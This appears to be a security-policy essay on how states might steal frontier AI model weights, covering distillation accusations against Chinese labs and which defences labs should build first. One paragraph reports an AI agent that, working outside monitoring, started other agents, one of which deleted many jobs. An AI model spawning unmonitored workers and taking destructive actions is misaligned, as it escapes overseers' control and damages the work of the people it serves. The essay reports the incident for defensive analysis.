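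China's foreign ministry called the US accusations unfounded, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in China's state-run Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) quote the commerce ministry describing distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies over the accusations.

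The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied by mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. DeepSeek updated both models after their first release, which may explain part of the discrepancy. The companies themselves support the broader accusation. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic described distillation campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories since February 2026, though Anthropic competes with those laboratories.

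The agencies allege that Moonshot AI used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, the export order took it offline for 18 days, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. If the agencies are right, Moonshot put the copied answers to use in less than eight weeks.

This record can be read as evidence against the idea that China is waiting to steal only the decisive model. Chinese companies copied one model after another instead of waiting for the best one, and American developers responded with stricter customer checks and closer monitoring. A government planning a single decisive theft would have had reason to restrain companies whose copying prompted these defenses. If the Chinese government knew about the copying, as the agencies think likely, it apparently allowed it to continue.

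But distillation is easy to repeat. A company that loses an account can open another, so copying today's model hardly hurts its chances of copying the next. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, stealth is close to persistence, and the copier has no reason to wait. Stealing weights, by contrast, may use up access that took years to build. The companies in the advisory are also not intelligence services, and a government that knows what they are doing is not necessarily directing it. Their impatience is therefore weak evidence of how a spy agency would treat its one good chance at a theft.

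Distillation also strengthens the case for waiting to steal the weights. Suppose today's best American model would be worth 10 to the state, and distillation already gives the state's companies 6 of that. Stealing the weights would then add only 4. If the developer uses the decisive model only internally, outsiders can't distill it, so stealing it would bring its full value. For a foothold with a 3 percent monthly loss, the decisive model would then need to be worth only about 1.7 times as much as today's to justify a two-year wait, compared with 4.2 times without distillation.

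If the developer releases the decisive model, distillation makes that model less valuable to steal too, so the state has no more reason to wait than before. The second reading is therefore most convincing for the secret research models that the critics have in mind. It is also better supported than the first, because it requires only that distillation works, while the first depends on inferring an intelligence service's plans from the behavior of private companies.

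The agencies want American companies to detect distillation, share information about it and subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers so that the copies are less useful. If this works, China would lose more by waiting and might steal weights earlier. That would be bad if China could steal repeatedly without being caught. But if an early theft revealed China's access, the laboratory would have lost a lesser model and would have a chance to close the route before the decisive model was built.

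### What defenders should do first

A laboratory worried about a patient attacker should first look for access the attacker may already have. In 48 percent of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the victim first learned of the intrusion from someone outside the organization. Kutscher points out that many companies also keep their records for only 90 days, so they may be unable to tell how a year-old intrusion began, a problem that BRICKSTORM investigators often faced. If a laboratory removes an intruder without finding the original way in, the intruder may soon return, so the laboratory needs records that go back years.

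An incident at Anthropic shows how much a laboratory can miss inside its own systems. According to ai.rud.is, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on computers with very sensitive resources, outside the company's automated monitoring. The agent started others, one of which deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic learned of the unmonitored agents only because of the deletions, which a thief would take care to avoid. Even then, it could not confirm what the agent had been trying to do because it had no record to check.

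The timing of a search matters as much as its quality. The five independent footholds give the state a 34 percent chance of still having at least one after two years. If the laboratory searches just before the decisive model exists and finds each surviving foothold with a probability of 70 percent, that chance falls to about 11 percent. A search two years earlier would have left the state plenty of time to replace the footholds it lost. One search is also not enough, because an intruder may be watching the investigators and preparing to return, as the silent copy of BRICKSTORM shows.

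Since any search can miss something, a laboratory should also move to clean systems before an important training run. New equipment, new accounts and freshly installed software would leave behind most of an intruder's footholds, including undiscovered ones. The new accounts are essential because the BRICKSTORM intruders often moved through networks with valid passwords and copied servers that stored more passwords. A recruited employee would move to the new systems too, so the laboratory would also have to reconsider who needs access.

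New systems may already be compromised. Anthropic's August report warns that the company's exposure grows as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security varies. Even if the new systems are clean, intruders can start trying to break in again on the first day. The laboratory would therefore do best to move to new systems shortly before training begins, and to do so for every large run so that the move does not reveal which model matters.

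The stronger defenses also have to be ready early. Suppose they take 12 months to install and a thief needs one month to copy the weights. If a laboratory starts installing them six months before the decisive model exists, the thief has six months to copy it before the defenses are ready. To leave the thief less than a month, the laboratory has to start more than 11 months ahead, when it may have little evidence that the model is coming.

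Companies may not start early enough on their own. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, told the Financial Times that better protection would require isolated systems, stronger supply-chain controls and tighter limits on employee access, as Mehta recounts. These measures could slow the development of new models. That delay would hurt a company in competition with its rivals, while much of the benefit of better security would go to the country as a whole. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the laboratories "should frankly be required to do a lot more."

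### If a state can get in whenever it wants

The strongest objection to these priorities is that a state may not need to keep its existing access. If it can break in again when the decisive model appears, removing its old footholds achieves little. Suppose its existing access has an 8 percent chance of surviving, and it has a 50 percent chance of gaining new access in time. Its total chance of having access is then 54 percent. If the laboratory removes every old foothold, that chance falls only to 50 percent.

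Recent evidence strengthens this reply. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic's September threat report describes an automated system that searched network equipment software and produced more than a dozen possible zero-day findings in a single month. In *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), Anthropic adds that an automated attack method it first documented in a suspected state campaign has since spread to every class of attacker it investigated. Prompt patching can't prevent attacks that begin before a patch exists, and Kutscher estimates that attackers now start exploiting a flaw about seven days before its patch is available, on average.

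After finding a possible flaw in a piece of network equipment, the state would still have to confirm that the flaw worked, get from that equipment to the protected systems and copy the weights without being noticed. A capable state might do this quickly against a company at SL3. RAND describes the strongest operations as having a thousand specialists working for several years, which suggests that the theft would take much longer against a company with the defenses that the SL5 task force proposes.

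The time needed to break in again matters even if the state eventually succeeds. If regaining access adds four months to a five-month operation, the state can use its stolen copy nine months after the model appears. Chinese companies that were seven months behind would have matched the model by then. Removing old footholds can therefore make a theft pointless even when it can't prevent it. If regaining access takes only two weeks, the state still gets the model about six weeks before its own companies can match it, so the searches achieve much less.

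Easy access would also weaken the critics' case. A state that could steal models whenever it wanted would have little reason to wait, so the laboratory would face repeated thefts instead of one well-timed theft. Delaying the first theft would then regain some of its value, because it would deprive the state of a model it wanted to use immediately.

No one outside the laboratories and intelligence services knows how quickly a state could get back in. Until defenders know more, they have good reason to prioritize limits on outgoing data, because those limits slow an intruder who arrived last week as much as one who has been inside for years.
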